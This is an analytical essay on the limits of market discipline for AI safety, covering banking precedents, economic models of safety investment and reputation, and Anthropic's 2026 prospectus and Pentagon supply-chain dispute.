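# The limits of market discipline for AI safety when developers are unprofitable or do not deploy externally

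## What market discipline is and what it needs in order to work

Market discipline is the pressure that customers, funders and insurers put on a firm to limit risk. A lender that thinks a borrower is reckless can charge a higher rate or refuse the loan, and an unhappy customer can go elsewhere, without a government order. In AI, the hope is that customers, investors and insurers will press frontier developers, the companies that build models at or near the limit of current capability, for safety assurance. Safety assurance is evidence, checked by someone other than the developer, that a system and the company's practices are acceptably safe.

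Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, question whether market pressure is enough. They propose that independent experts with access to confidential information inspect frontier developers, and they expect markets to create much of the demand for these audits. But they note that some developers do not prioritise business customers, or even releasing anything outside the company (their example is Safe Superintelligence Inc.), and that others may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners. They consider it unclear how far market discipline can make AI safe and secure without binding rules, since the industry is young and its companies may not make a profit for years. The passage is a few sentences long and gives no data, so it is better treated as a doubt to test than as a finding.

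The doubt about market discipline depends partly on where a company uses its models. External deployment means making a model available to people or firms outside the company that built it. Internal deployment means using it inside that company, for example to write code or do research. Brundage and colleagues count both as deployment, provided the use is direct and economically relevant, and they note that a company may build a frontier model and deploy it only internally. They add that a model can cause harm even if it never reaches an outside user.

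### What the banking literature adds

The term "market discipline" comes from finance, as does much of the evidence about it. *Market Discipline* (Lane, 1993) gives four conditions that must hold for market forces to stop any borrower from running up debts it cannot sustain: capital markets are open, lenders can find out what the borrower already owes, nobody expects a bailout, and the borrower responds to market signals. The bailout condition matters because a lender who counts on a rescue has little reason to ask what the borrower is doing with the money.

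In *Market discipline and financial stability*, a speech he gave as head of the Bank for International Settlements (an institution that serves central banks), Crockett (2001) described how market discipline works. Investors charge more to fund activities whose returns do not justify their risks, or they lend less, and the threat that the firm will fail reinforces both responses. Crockett argued that this keeps a financial system stable only if market participants have enough information, the ability to process it correctly, the right incentives and a mechanism for exercising discipline.

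Crockett acknowledged that these requirements often go unmet. Whoever researches a firm's risks pays the full cost while everyone else shares the benefit, so too little research gets done. His example was the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose trading partners knew very little about its exposures. Even well-informed investors may go along with a boom they distrust, because betting against it can mean years of forgone profit. Crockett concluded that markets are reasonably good at ranking institutions by risk at a given moment but much worse at noticing risk that builds up across a whole system. The usual indicators of risk tend to be lowest near the peak of a boom. If AI investors behave similarly, they could learn to tell a careful developer from a careless one and still miss that every developer was taking more risk than the year before.

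Investors may also know about a risk without being able to make the firm change it. *Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies* (Bliss and Flannery, 2001) distinguishes monitoring from influence. Monitoring means that investors understand changes in a firm's condition and promptly build them into the price of its shares and bonds. Influence means that a fall in those prices leads managers to fix the problem. Earlier research had given monitoring good support, but the evidence for influence came mostly from extreme cases such as Penn Central, the American railway company that had to file for bankruptcy after its short-term lenders refused to renew their loans.

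Bliss and Flannery looked for routine investor influence on managers in the records of 107 American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) between 1986 and 1998. They first checked whether managers changed course, on dividends for instance, in the quarters after the prices of their company's stock and bonds moved. They then checked whether those changes raised the value of the securities, as one would expect if managers were giving investors what they wanted. Price moves did precede some actions, but there was very little evidence that the actions raised the value of the securities, and Bliss and Flannery called their evidence of influence "weak and, at best, mixed". The study is biased toward finding no investor influence because government supervisors are more likely than investors to force out the management of a troubled bank. It is also limited to banks, which carry unusually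 heavy debt.

Bliss and Flannery also note that investors in the same firm can want different things. A bondholder mainly wants the firm to avoid default, while a shareholder may welcome extra risk if the expected return compensates for it. Shareholder pressure can therefore push a firm toward risk, and the definitions of monitoring and influence do not exclude such pressure.

Regulators used the idea anyway. In 1999 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, proposed market discipline as one of three pillars of regulation, alongside minimum capital standards and supervisory review, and adopted it in the Basel II rules of 2004. Some advocates had earlier argued that market discipline was a reason to deregulate, because officials need not duplicate work that market participants already do. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Market Discipline* (2013), the financial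 crisis of 2007–2009 largely ended that argument. Knight (2003), in *Three observations on market discipline*, had already called market discipline necessary for financial stability but not sufficient. Bankers and their regulators thus have long experience of market discipline alongside supervision, while Brundage and colleagues are asking about market discipline on its own.

### Five links from risk to safer conduct

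Lane and Crockett had lenders and investors in mind, and the danger that worried them was financial. A frontier developer answers to customers and insurers as well, and the danger includes physical harm, crime and stolen data. With those changes made, the banking conditions come to five links:

1. Exposure: someone outside the firm bears part of the risk.
2. Observation: that person or company can see the risk.
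3. Action: they can do something about it, by leaving, paying less, or refusing capital or insurance.
4. Impact: the developer feels what they have done.
5. Response: the developer becomes safer, and does not simply hide the problem.

Exposure covers Lane's rule against expected bailouts and Crockett's point about incentives. Observation requires both information and the skill to interpret it, which Crockett listed separately. Action requires an alternative. Crockett recalled that governments after the Second World War could finance their deficits from captive savings, and savers who cannot move their money cannot discipline a borrower. Lane's last condition, that the borrower respond, and Bliss and Flannery's "influence" both combine impact and response. The two are worth separating for AI, because a company with plenty of cash might be little affected by a lost contract, while a company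 that is badly affected might decide that better publicity is cheaper than better engineering.

Suppose a bank buys a model to answer its customers' questions, and the model quotes the wrong penalty for repaying a mortgage early or shows one customer's balance to someone else. The bank has to compensate people and explain itself to its regulator, but its contract with the developer can change who bears the losses. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, report that AI suppliers have resorted to unlimited indemnities, promises to cover the customer's losses, to keep up sales. An indemnity makes the developer pay for a failure, but it also gives the bank less reason to check the product carefully.

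Observation is harder for the bank. It can try the model on last year's customer queries before signing and count complaints afterwards, but it cannot easily find out how the developer trained the model, which faults the developer's staff already know about, or how well the company guards customer data. The developer therefore knows more about the risk than its customers, funders and insurers do, which economists call information asymmetry. Brundage and colleagues warn that this leads to adverse selection, in which careful developers pay for safety while careless ones make the same claims at lower cost. A bank that cannot tell the two apart has no reason to pay extra for the careful one. An independent audit would help, since many banks could rely on one assessment instead of each attempting its own.

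If the bank detects the trouble, it can switch developers or demand a lower price, as long as its contract lets it leave and a rival sells something comparable. The developer will notice if the account is large or if other banks hear why it closed. It may then trace the wrong answers to their cause, fix the model and test more widely before the next release. It may instead tune the model until it passes the bank's acceptance test, leaving the underlying fault for the next buyer to discover. Developers do face this temptation. Tomei and colleagues cite a catalogue of 43 "questionable research practices" that misrepresent what AI systems can do without amounting to outright misconduct.

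Now suppose a criminal uses the same model to write malicious software that shuts down a hospital. The loss to the hospital and its patients is an externality, a harm to people who neither bought the model nor invested in its developer. Even if the bank is an alert and demanding customer, it could still have no financial reason to raise the matter. Brundage and colleagues cite unpriced externalities as one reason market forces might be too weak. They see mandatory audits as a hedge against this, but concede that a mandate could burden innovators without a matching gain in safety.

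### The case for relying on markets

Tomei and colleagues are more hopeful. They observe that uncertainty about AI risk already keeps large companies from buying AI. Those companies treat AI risk as ordinary business risk but lack the tools to measure or reduce it. A developer that could settle their doubts would sell more, so safety would also increase revenue. Tomei and colleagues describe four ways to make this happen, each with a precedent from another industry.

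An insurer takes on part of the risk and sets its price according to how the customer behaves. When premiums on commercial buildings rose in areas prone to natural disasters, owners installed new roofs to lower their premiums. Cyber insurers likewise charge less for good security and turn away firms with inadequate security, although Tomei and colleagues describe that market as still in its infancy. Auditing lets outsiders observe a company's practices. After its security was criticized during the pandemic, Zoom brought in two outside firms, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, and later introduced end-to-end encryption.

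Procurement strengthens action by letting large buyers set conditions. The American military spends $916 billion a year under detailed purchasing rules, and suppliers who want its contracts design their products to meet those rules. NASA's requirements for the Apollo programme similarly led suppliers to design spacecraft for reliability. Investors can use due diligence, which means investigating a company before investing in it. The precedent is BP, which lost $105 billion, or 55 per cent of its market value, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Investors then pressed it to disclose its liabilities and risks in full.

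These precedents vary in strength. BP's investors and Zoom's critics applied pressure after the problems had become public, and pressure that comes this late is less useful when a first accident could be very large. In all four cases, the firm wanted something that an outsider could withhold, whether cheaper insurance, users, a government contract or a decent share price.

Tomei and colleagues also set out the investor's side of the argument in a formula:

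RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

The risk-adjusted value (RAV) of an investment is E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is how much the return might vary, and λ is the investor's aversion to risk. Suppose two AI companies both have an expected return of 20, but one has a σ of 10 and the other a σ of 30. An investor with a λ of 0.5 values them at 15 and 5, which gives the steadier company a large advantage in raising money. That advantage nearly disappears if λ is 0.1, because the values are then 19 and 17. Tomei and colleagues say that λ is low during AI hype cycles, which fits Crockett's account of booms. They also note that E(X) is the investor's private return, so it excludes harm to third parties unless someone deliberately includes it.

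In the model, information asymmetry changes the investor's risk aversion, λ, according to the formula λ(I) = λ₀ · e^(s·I). I is the degree of asymmetry, λ₀ is the investor's risk aversion when nothing is hidden, and s is the direction and strength of the effect. If s is +0.5, one unit of asymmetry raises λ by about 65 per cent, and the investor becomes too cautious. If s is −0.5, λ falls by about 39 per cent, and investors take risks they would refuse if better informed. The formula does not establish which case describes AI investors, but it implies that disclosure could raise investment in some companies and reduce it in others, which makes voluntary disclosure awkward for developers as a group.

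Standard disclosure is still central to the proposal, because insurers, auditors, buyers and investors all need much the same facts. Tomei and colleagues want developers to report, in a common format, information such as how they allocate computing power, what incidents have occurred and what their models can do, with figures for error rates and data breaches. Non-specialists could then compare companies. Tomei and colleagues expect this to create a "virtuous cycle" in which the developer with the lowest risk attracts capital, gets better terms and wins contracts, and its competitors copy it.

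They want market mechanisms to work alongside regulation and do not claim that market forces alone can protect society. Brundage and colleagues expect developers that pass rigorous audits to gain an edge with customers, insurers and investors. The two papers agree more than their emphases suggest, but they differ on how many developers the market can influence. The virtuous cycle begins with a developer that wants contracts, insurance or capital badly enough to change its conduct, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that every frontier developer does.

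## How customer demand can pay for safety, and which harms it leaves out

The bank in the earlier example wants a reliable model because it is responsible for the model's mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out how much safety such demand can pay for. The paper's analysis is mathematical and uses no data from real firms, so it can show which costs a developer would bear but not how large they are.

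### Tsoy's model, step by step

Tsoy's example is a group of competing travel agencies that all answer customers with the same provider's language model. The model lowers the agencies' costs, but it sometimes gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency's reputation suffers. The provider and the agencies each try to make as much profit as they can, and they act in a fixed order:

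1. The provider decides how much safety work to do on the model.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each agency decides how much safety work to add for its own use.
4. The agencies compete by choosing how much to sell.

In the basic version, only the agencies pay for accidents. The provider has no legal liability and its reputation is not at stake, but it still has a motive to invest in safety because an agency that expects fewer accidents will pay a higher fee.

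An agency's cost for each unit it sells is:

c = a + b/n^β

Here, n is the effective amount of data used in safety training, a is the cost that would remain after perfect training, b is the extra cost of accidents when n is 1, and β measures how quickly that extra cost falls as n grows. If a is 40, b is 10 and β is 0.5, the agency's cost is 50 when n is 1, 41 when n is 100, and 40.1 when n is 10,000. The first hundredfold increase in data lowers the agency's cost by 9, and the second lowers it by only 0.9.

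The provider and the agency both contribute to n. The agency's data count in full because they come from its own line of work. The provider's data are less relevant, so Tsoy raises their quantity to a power, ρ, between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 100 of the provider's examples help an agency as much as 10 of its own. But the provider's examples help every agency, while an agency's examples help only itself.

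Each agency has a target for n and makes up the difference between that target and the provider's contribution. If the target is 50 and the provider's work is worth 10, each agency adds 40. If the provider raises its contribution to 30, each agency adds 20, and the chatbot travellers use is no safer than before. The provider's extra work still saves several agencies from each doing the same work. But it makes the chatbot safer only if the provider's contribution alone exceeds 50, so a provider's safety budget is a poor measure of how safe its customers' products are.

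Competition gives the agencies a reason to set a high target. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so part of its profit is taken from theirs. Tsoy finds that competing agencies set a target above the level that would maximise the combined profit of the agencies and the provider. With five agencies, a β of 1, and a similarity between their products of 0.5 (where 1 would make them interchangeable), Tsoy's formulas give a target about 53 per cent above that level.

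But adding competitors does not always increase safety. With the same settings, going from two agencies to five lowers each agency's target by about 17 per cent, because each one earns less and has less to invest.

### Why the provider may do too little

The provider pays for safety work before it negotiates fees with its customers, and can then recover only part of what the work saves them. Suppose the work would cost the provider 6 and save its customers 10, for a joint gain of 4. With half the bargaining power, the provider could raise its fees by only 5. It would lose 1, so it would not do the work. It would need more than 60 per cent of the bargaining power to profit.

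The customers should be willing to pay the missing 1, since they would still gain 4 overall. But each customer bargains alone, and one that paid extra would help its competitors as much as itself, which Tsoy calls a collective-action problem. The safety shortfall can also be larger than in the example. When the agencies pay a fixed subscription and still do some safety work of their own, a provider with half the bargaining power and a ρ of 0.5 does only about a quarter of the safety work that would maximise the industry's profit.

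Now suppose the same work would also prevent a harm of 100 to outsiders, such as the hospital patients in the earlier example. The work is now worth 110 to society, but the provider would still spend 6 and recover only 5, so it has no financial reason to do it. With 70 per cent of the bargaining power, the provider would recover 7 and do the work. The patients would then be safer, but only because the same work also saved the customers money. The provider would earn nothing from work that protected the patients without saving the customers money.

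Tsoy's main measure of welfare has a similar gap, because it counts profits and the value that buyers get from their purchases but leaves out direct harm from accidents. An appendix adds harm to consumers. Counting this harm justifies more safety work if training can remove most of it. Otherwise it may not, because safer products are cheaper to supply, so firms sell more of them, and every sale carries some risk that training cannot remove. Harm in this version still grows in proportion to sales, which is more realistic for bad travel advice than for an attack on a hospital.

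The appendix also shows that if a regulator moves existing liability from customers to the provider without adding any, safety investment stays the same, because the provider charges a higher fee. By that logic, a supplier's indemnity would change who pays for an accident but not how often accidents happen. However, the result assumes that both sides know how safe the model is, and the bank in the earlier example didn't know.

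Tsoy states that the model covers lower-impact errors, which decline smoothly as training data grow, and not catastrophic risks. Tsoy also assumes that the customer firms are alike, that access to the AI model does not let one firm drive out the others, and that extra safety training never makes the AI model less useful. In a sketch of a market with several providers, Tsoy expects competition to lower fees but leave safety investment roughly unchanged. If customers switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, total safety work generally falls because no provider is doing work that benefits everyone.

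### When a weak rule makes the product less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a simpler supply chain. A "generalist" builds a model and a "specialist" adapts it for a particular use. They agree how to split the revenue before either invests, and a safer product earns more. In the simplest version, each side's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

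If they split the revenue equally and no rule applies, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5, and makes a profit of 0.1875. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist, but not the generalist, to deliver a product with a safety of at least 0.49, slightly below the current level. The generalist can now do no safety work and leave the specialist to meet the requirement alone. The specialist complies because it still makes a profit of 0.0049. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

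Without the rule, doing nothing would have left the generalist with a worse product and less revenue, because the specialist would have added 0.25 either way. The fall in safety from 0.5 to 0.49 is small, but Laufer and colleagues prove that in this kind of game, for any revenue split that gives both sides a share, some weak rule on the specialist will backfire. The range of rules that backfire is wider when the generalist takes more of the revenue.

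Stronger rules on both sides can instead raise both safety and earnings. If the generalist has to reach 0.5 and the specialist has to bring the product up to 1, safety doubles and each side earns 0.25, more than either earned without regulation. They could not achieve this by promising each other to do more, because once the generalist had invested, the specialist would gain by stopping short of 1. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

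Tsoy finds no backfiring, even with minimum standards, and attributes the difference to the stylized costs in Laufer and colleagues' model and to how that model handles competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain probably matters a good deal. In Tsoy's model, the fee is set after the provider's safety work and reflects it, so a provider that does less safety work earns less. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the generalist's share is fixed beforehand. If real contracts are more like the second case, rules that apply only to banks or hospitals that use AI could lead the developer to do less safety work.

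In both models, safety benefits the buyer financially, through fewer accidents or higher sales. Neither can show that real buyers know enough about an AI model to pay for its safety, or that they want the same kind of safety as the public does.

### What business buyers ask for

Brundage and colleagues explain why buyers might struggle to judge safety. Most outside assessments of AI systems rely on public information, which rarely includes exactly how a test was run or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. When a developer gives assessors deeper access, it can influence when they do the assessment, what it covers and what they publish. Buyers can still check the price, the contract, what happens to their data and whether the product works, so they will probably concentrate on those.

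Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, provided similar evidence in the prospectus it filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. A prospectus promotes the shares, but it also has to disclose the risks. Anthropic warned that customers could spend less, switch to cheaper models or adopt open-source ones, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). It also warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or demand extra contractual protections, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The commentator thezvi adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the prospectus discusses data-retention issues with Fable, one of Anthropic's models.

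These are the concerns of a buyer protecting its own business. They overlap with public safety only in some cases, such as when a model leaks data or fails without warning, which can also hurt people outside the contract.

Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy frontier AI, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. American defence contracting already uses certificates, though not always to promote safety. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) tells contractors to expect requests to certify their position on Anthropic's products. The Pentagon is the customer behind those requests, and it complained that Claude had too many restrictions.

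### The Pentagon asks for fewer limits

Anthropic held a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The military began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. Six months later, the military insisted on being able to use the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to a court filing described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

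The talks failed, and on February 27, 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. In early March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from the department's systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

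Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, has described the disagreement in purely commercial terms. In an interview on November 20, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, which made it no use as a supplier to a department whose supply chain consists of weapons developers. These restrictions are much broader than the two Anthropic says it kept.

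The Pentagon also complained about Claude's reliability. Anthropic had trained some restrictions into the model, and MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that these had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority of a federal appeals court, accepted that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage" when the military expected it to.

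A commander therefore sees a model that refuses an order as defective. Like the hospital's patients, the people the restrictions protect, such as Americans under surveillance, are not parties to the contract. The customer was prepared to drop a supplier to get rid of those restrictions.

The courts disagree about whether the Pentagon was acting as a customer. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the designation under one of the two laws. According to National Law Review's *National Security Is “Not a Blank Check”* (2026), she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, denied the company proper notice and a hearing, and exceeded the Secretary's legal authority. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. If Lin is right, much of what happened to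 Anthropic was political punishment and is weak evidence of what buyers want.

On September 25 the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, which is closer to ordinary commercial behaviour. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that a supplier can do this without bad intentions by training restrictions into a model. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had been thinking of sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

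Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to reconsider. The administration urged the court on November 18 to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Anthropic's victory in California does not lift the surviving designation, so defence contractors still have to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors who rely on Claude face breach of contract and disruption to their services.

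The pressure has cost Anthropic business, though how much is uncertain. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic estimates its lost business in the billions of dollars, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), but no court has confirmed that estimate. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it cited a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*.

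The original contract's full value of $200 million was less than 2 per cent of the $11.6 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for April to June alone. Anthropic has kept its two restrictions, which would have been much harder for a developer with one or two large customers. Under the majority's reading of the law, any supplier in Anthropic's position now has to weigh the same threat.

Some government buyers have behaved differently from the Pentagon. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* reports that the Department of Energy's top IT official said "everybody wants" Claude, and that the Federal Communications Commission ordered it in May and July. It also mentions reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos model. The military kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after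 the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites. Even the Pentagon, which objected most loudly to Anthropic's terms, apparently found the product too useful to give up at once.

The Pentagon's position also did not rule out all restrictions, at least on paper. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. These sound very much like the terms over which Anthropic lost its place. The difference may lie in the exact wording or in how each company would enforce it. The appeals court gave weight to Anthropic's willingness to enforce its contract through training. A customer that tolerates a restriction in a contract but not in the model itself gives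 developers a reason to prefer contractual restrictions, which are weaker.

### Does Anthropic's growth show that safety sells?

Anthropic's sales are the obvious counterexample. The company, known for its warnings about AI, publicly turned down the Pentagon and then sold more than ever. Its revenue for April to June 2026 was almost 15 times that of a year earlier. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, compared with just over 950 a year before, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

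These figures show that a company with a reputation for caution can still grow quickly, but they are much weaker evidence that caution caused the growth. Revenue was already rising about as fast before the Pentagon dispute, from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. Anthropic attributes the growth to demand for its models, adoption by businesses, and new products such as Claude Code (its programming tool) and Claude Cowork.

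Much of the increase came from Anthropic's existing customers. At the end of September the company reported net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, which means these customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before. They had accepted its safety record when they first signed up, so the later increase needs another explanation. New uses explain it more simply than trust does, though trust may have helped if it made customers willing to hand over more sensitive work. *Anthropic 招股书披露生态打法* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that more than half of the customers spending at least $100,000 a year now use both Anthropic's developer platform and its own applications, up from about 30 per cent at the end of 2025.

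The same article also reports that the top-spending 5 per cent of business customers who use Claude Code spend about 20 times as much each month as ordinary business customers who do not. This overstates the tool's effect, because it compares the biggest spenders in one group with typical members of the other, but it does suggest that business spending is going towards Claude Code.

Anthropic's slower third quarter helps test whether customers choose its models mainly for safety, because the company's reputation for caution presumably did not collapse over the summer. Revenue rose by about 45 per cent, to $16.8 billion, after growing by nearly 150 per cent in the previous quarter. thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to product quality, citing users' dislike of several Anthropic models, OpenAI's impressive Astra, and Fable's data-retention issues. Some people also blame the season, and a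 company of that size cannot keep growing at the earlier rate for long anyway. The product-quality explanation is one commentator's interpretation, but if customers had been buying safety above all, a rival's better model should have mattered less.

thezvi also thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. That would be a strange choice if the company believed safety was what brought the customers in. Prospectuses are cautious documents with a different audience, though, so not much should rest on this.

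Measuring whether customers pay for safety requires comparing models of similar ability and price that differ in the evidence for their safety, to see whether buyers spend more on the models with better evidence. Anthropic's total revenue can't show how much of its demand comes from safety rather than from the quality of its programming tools.

Some customers are large enough to insist on such evidence. Anthropic's five biggest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none contributed more than 10 per cent. Most of its revenue comes from usage fees, so a dissatisfied customer can cut its spending without cancelling a subscription. In Tsoy's model, however, a provider that charges for usage invests less in safety than it would if it charged a fixed fee.

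## Why distant profits can weaken the incentive to be safe

When a customer leaves over a faulty model, the developer loses that year's fee and everything the customer would have paid later. Economists have long treated this future income as a reason for sellers to behave well when buyers cannot check quality in advance. But the strength of this incentive depends on how much the seller values that income today, and a company that expects to make losses for years may not value it highly.

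### Reputation as something to lose

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, ask when a firm will keep a promise that no court enforces. In their model, buyers can judge a product only after buying it, but they talk to one another, so a firm that sells one bad product loses all its future customers. The managers care only about money, and in each period they can either sell the good product they promised or charge the same price for a worse one that is cheaper to make.

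Even perfect word of mouth cannot keep a firm honest if competition pushes the price down to the cost of making a high-quality product, because the firm then earns no profit and loses nothing when its customers leave. Klein and Leffler conclude that a firm will keep quality up only if its continuing profit is worth more, in today's money, than the one-time gain from cheating. That profit need not be large. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, cheating pays only if it brings in more than 21 times as much in one period as honest trading would.

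Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, works out how much extra buyers have to pay to keep a seller honest. The working-paper version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives the price as:

p(q) = c(q) + r · (c(q) − c(q₀))

Here, c(q) is the cost of making a product of quality q, c(q₀) is the cost of making the worst product the firm can get away with, and r is the interest rate per period. Suppose the good product costs 10, the worst one costs 6, and r is 10 per cent. The price then has to be 10.4. A firm that cheats makes a profit of 4.4 once, while an honest firm makes 0.4 in every period, starting now, and those profits are also worth 4.4 today.

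The premium grows quickly when cheating is hard to detect. The price has to be about 12.4 if buyers take five periods to find out, and 14 if they have only a one-in-ten chance of noticing in any period. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something buyers may struggle to judge even after buying the product. The bank in the earlier example had the same problem with its AI model.

A legal minimum standard lowers the premium needed to keep a firm honest. If the worst permitted product costs 8 to make instead of 6, the firm saves less by cheating, and the premium falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The drawback is that some buyers would have preferred the cheaper product.

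Shapiro's model also shows why a firm that loses money early can still have something to lose. Buyers have no reason to trust a new firm, so it has to sell its good product for 6 at first and lose 4 on the sale. The later premium of 0.4 a period repays that loss. A developer can likewise lose money while it builds something valuable. Its incentive to protect that value depends on its future profits and on how likely it is to survive to collect them.

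### How delay and the risk of failure reduce the penalty

Franchise value is the present value of the future profits a firm would lose if it failed or lost its reputation. Suppose a developer will earn m a year, but only after T years without profit. Its discount rate is r, and each year it has a chance h of failing for reasons unrelated to safety.

A dollar of profit due in a year is worth less than a dollar today because the firm has to wait for it and might not survive to receive it. Its value today is:

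δ = (1 − h)/(1 + r)

A dollar due in two years is worth δ², and so on. The developer's first profit arrives at the end of year T + 1 and is worth m·δ^(T+1) today. The next is worth m·δ^(T+2). Adding up the whole series gives the franchise value:

V = m · δ^(T+1)/(1 − δ)

Suppose the developer can save 5 by skipping some safety tests. The shortcut has a 20 per cent chance of being discovered and destroying the whole franchise, so the expected penalty is a fifth of V. The table compares four developers that each expect to earn 10 a year and discount the future at 10 per cent.

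| Years before profits begin (T) | Yearly chance of failure (h) | Franchise value (V) | Expected penalty | Takes the shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 20 | No |
| 6 | 0 | about 56 | about 11 | No |
| 0 | 10% | 45 | 9 | No |
| 6 | 10% | about 13.5 | about 2.7 | Yes |

Only the developer with both distant profits and a serious risk of failure takes the shortcut, which becomes worthwhile once V falls below 25. With no risk of failure, that happens only when profits are more than 14 years away, but with a 10 per cent yearly risk, three years is enough. A patient company that is sure to survive can therefore wait a long time for profits and still have good reason to protect its reputation.

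The decision also depends on the size of the expected profits and the chance of detection. If the last developer expected to earn 100 a year instead of 10, its franchise would be worth about 135 and it would not take the shortcut. If the chance of detection were below 5 per cent, even the developer that is already profitable and certain to survive would take the shortcut.

These figures assume that a developer loses everything if it is exposed. Customers may be more forgiving, especially if they have built products around the model, which would make the expected penalty smaller. The figures also assume that the shortcut does not affect the developer's risk of failure, but a struggling company might cut corners precisely because it needs the money to survive.

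### Debt and harm the company cannot pay for

Maksimovic and Titman showed in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality* (1991) that debt can lead a firm to lower quality even when its reputation is worth protecting. Suppose a company with a franchise worth 100 is 5 short of what it must repay this month and cannot borrow more. If it defaults, its lenders take over and its owners lose everything. Skipping the safety tests would save the missing 5 and give the owners an 80 per cent chance of keeping the franchise. They would skip the tests, although the same company without debt would not.

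Owners may also want more risk when the company is not short of cash. Jensen and Meckling described this in *Theory of the Firm* (1976), and economists now call it risk-shifting. Suppose a company owes 80 and can choose between two projects. The safe one leaves it with 100, so the owners keep 20. The risky one has an even chance of leaving it with 150 or 30, which is worse on average, at 90. But the owners get 70 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so they can expect 35 rather than 20. The lenders can expect only 55 of the 80 they are owed.

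Lenders can anticipate this conflict and charge higher interest or restrict what the company does, so the owners may themselves be harmed by the conflict. The hospital patients in the earlier example cannot protect themselves in either of these ways.

The law could make the developer compensate the people it harms, but under limited liability its owners can lose no more than they invested, however large the harm. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell analysed how this kind of limit affects safety when people and firms cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Suppose a company with total assets of 50 has a 1 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 10, but the company can pay at most 50, so its expected cost is only 0.5. It would refuse to spend 2 to remove the risk entirely, even though doing so would prevent expected harm of 10. It would also have little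 reason to insure against damages it could never pay.

Reputation and liability therefore tend to be weak incentives for the same companies. If a developer has a franchise worth 13.5 and few other assets, neither its customers nor a court can take much from it. The two penalties also don't simply add up, because once damages have bankrupted a company, the loss of its reputation cannot punish it further.

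### When being first is worth more than being careful

Skipping safety tests saves money, but for a frontier developer the time saved may matter more. Tests can delay a release, and if the first company to reach some level of capability takes most of the market, a delay of a few months could cost far more than the tests.

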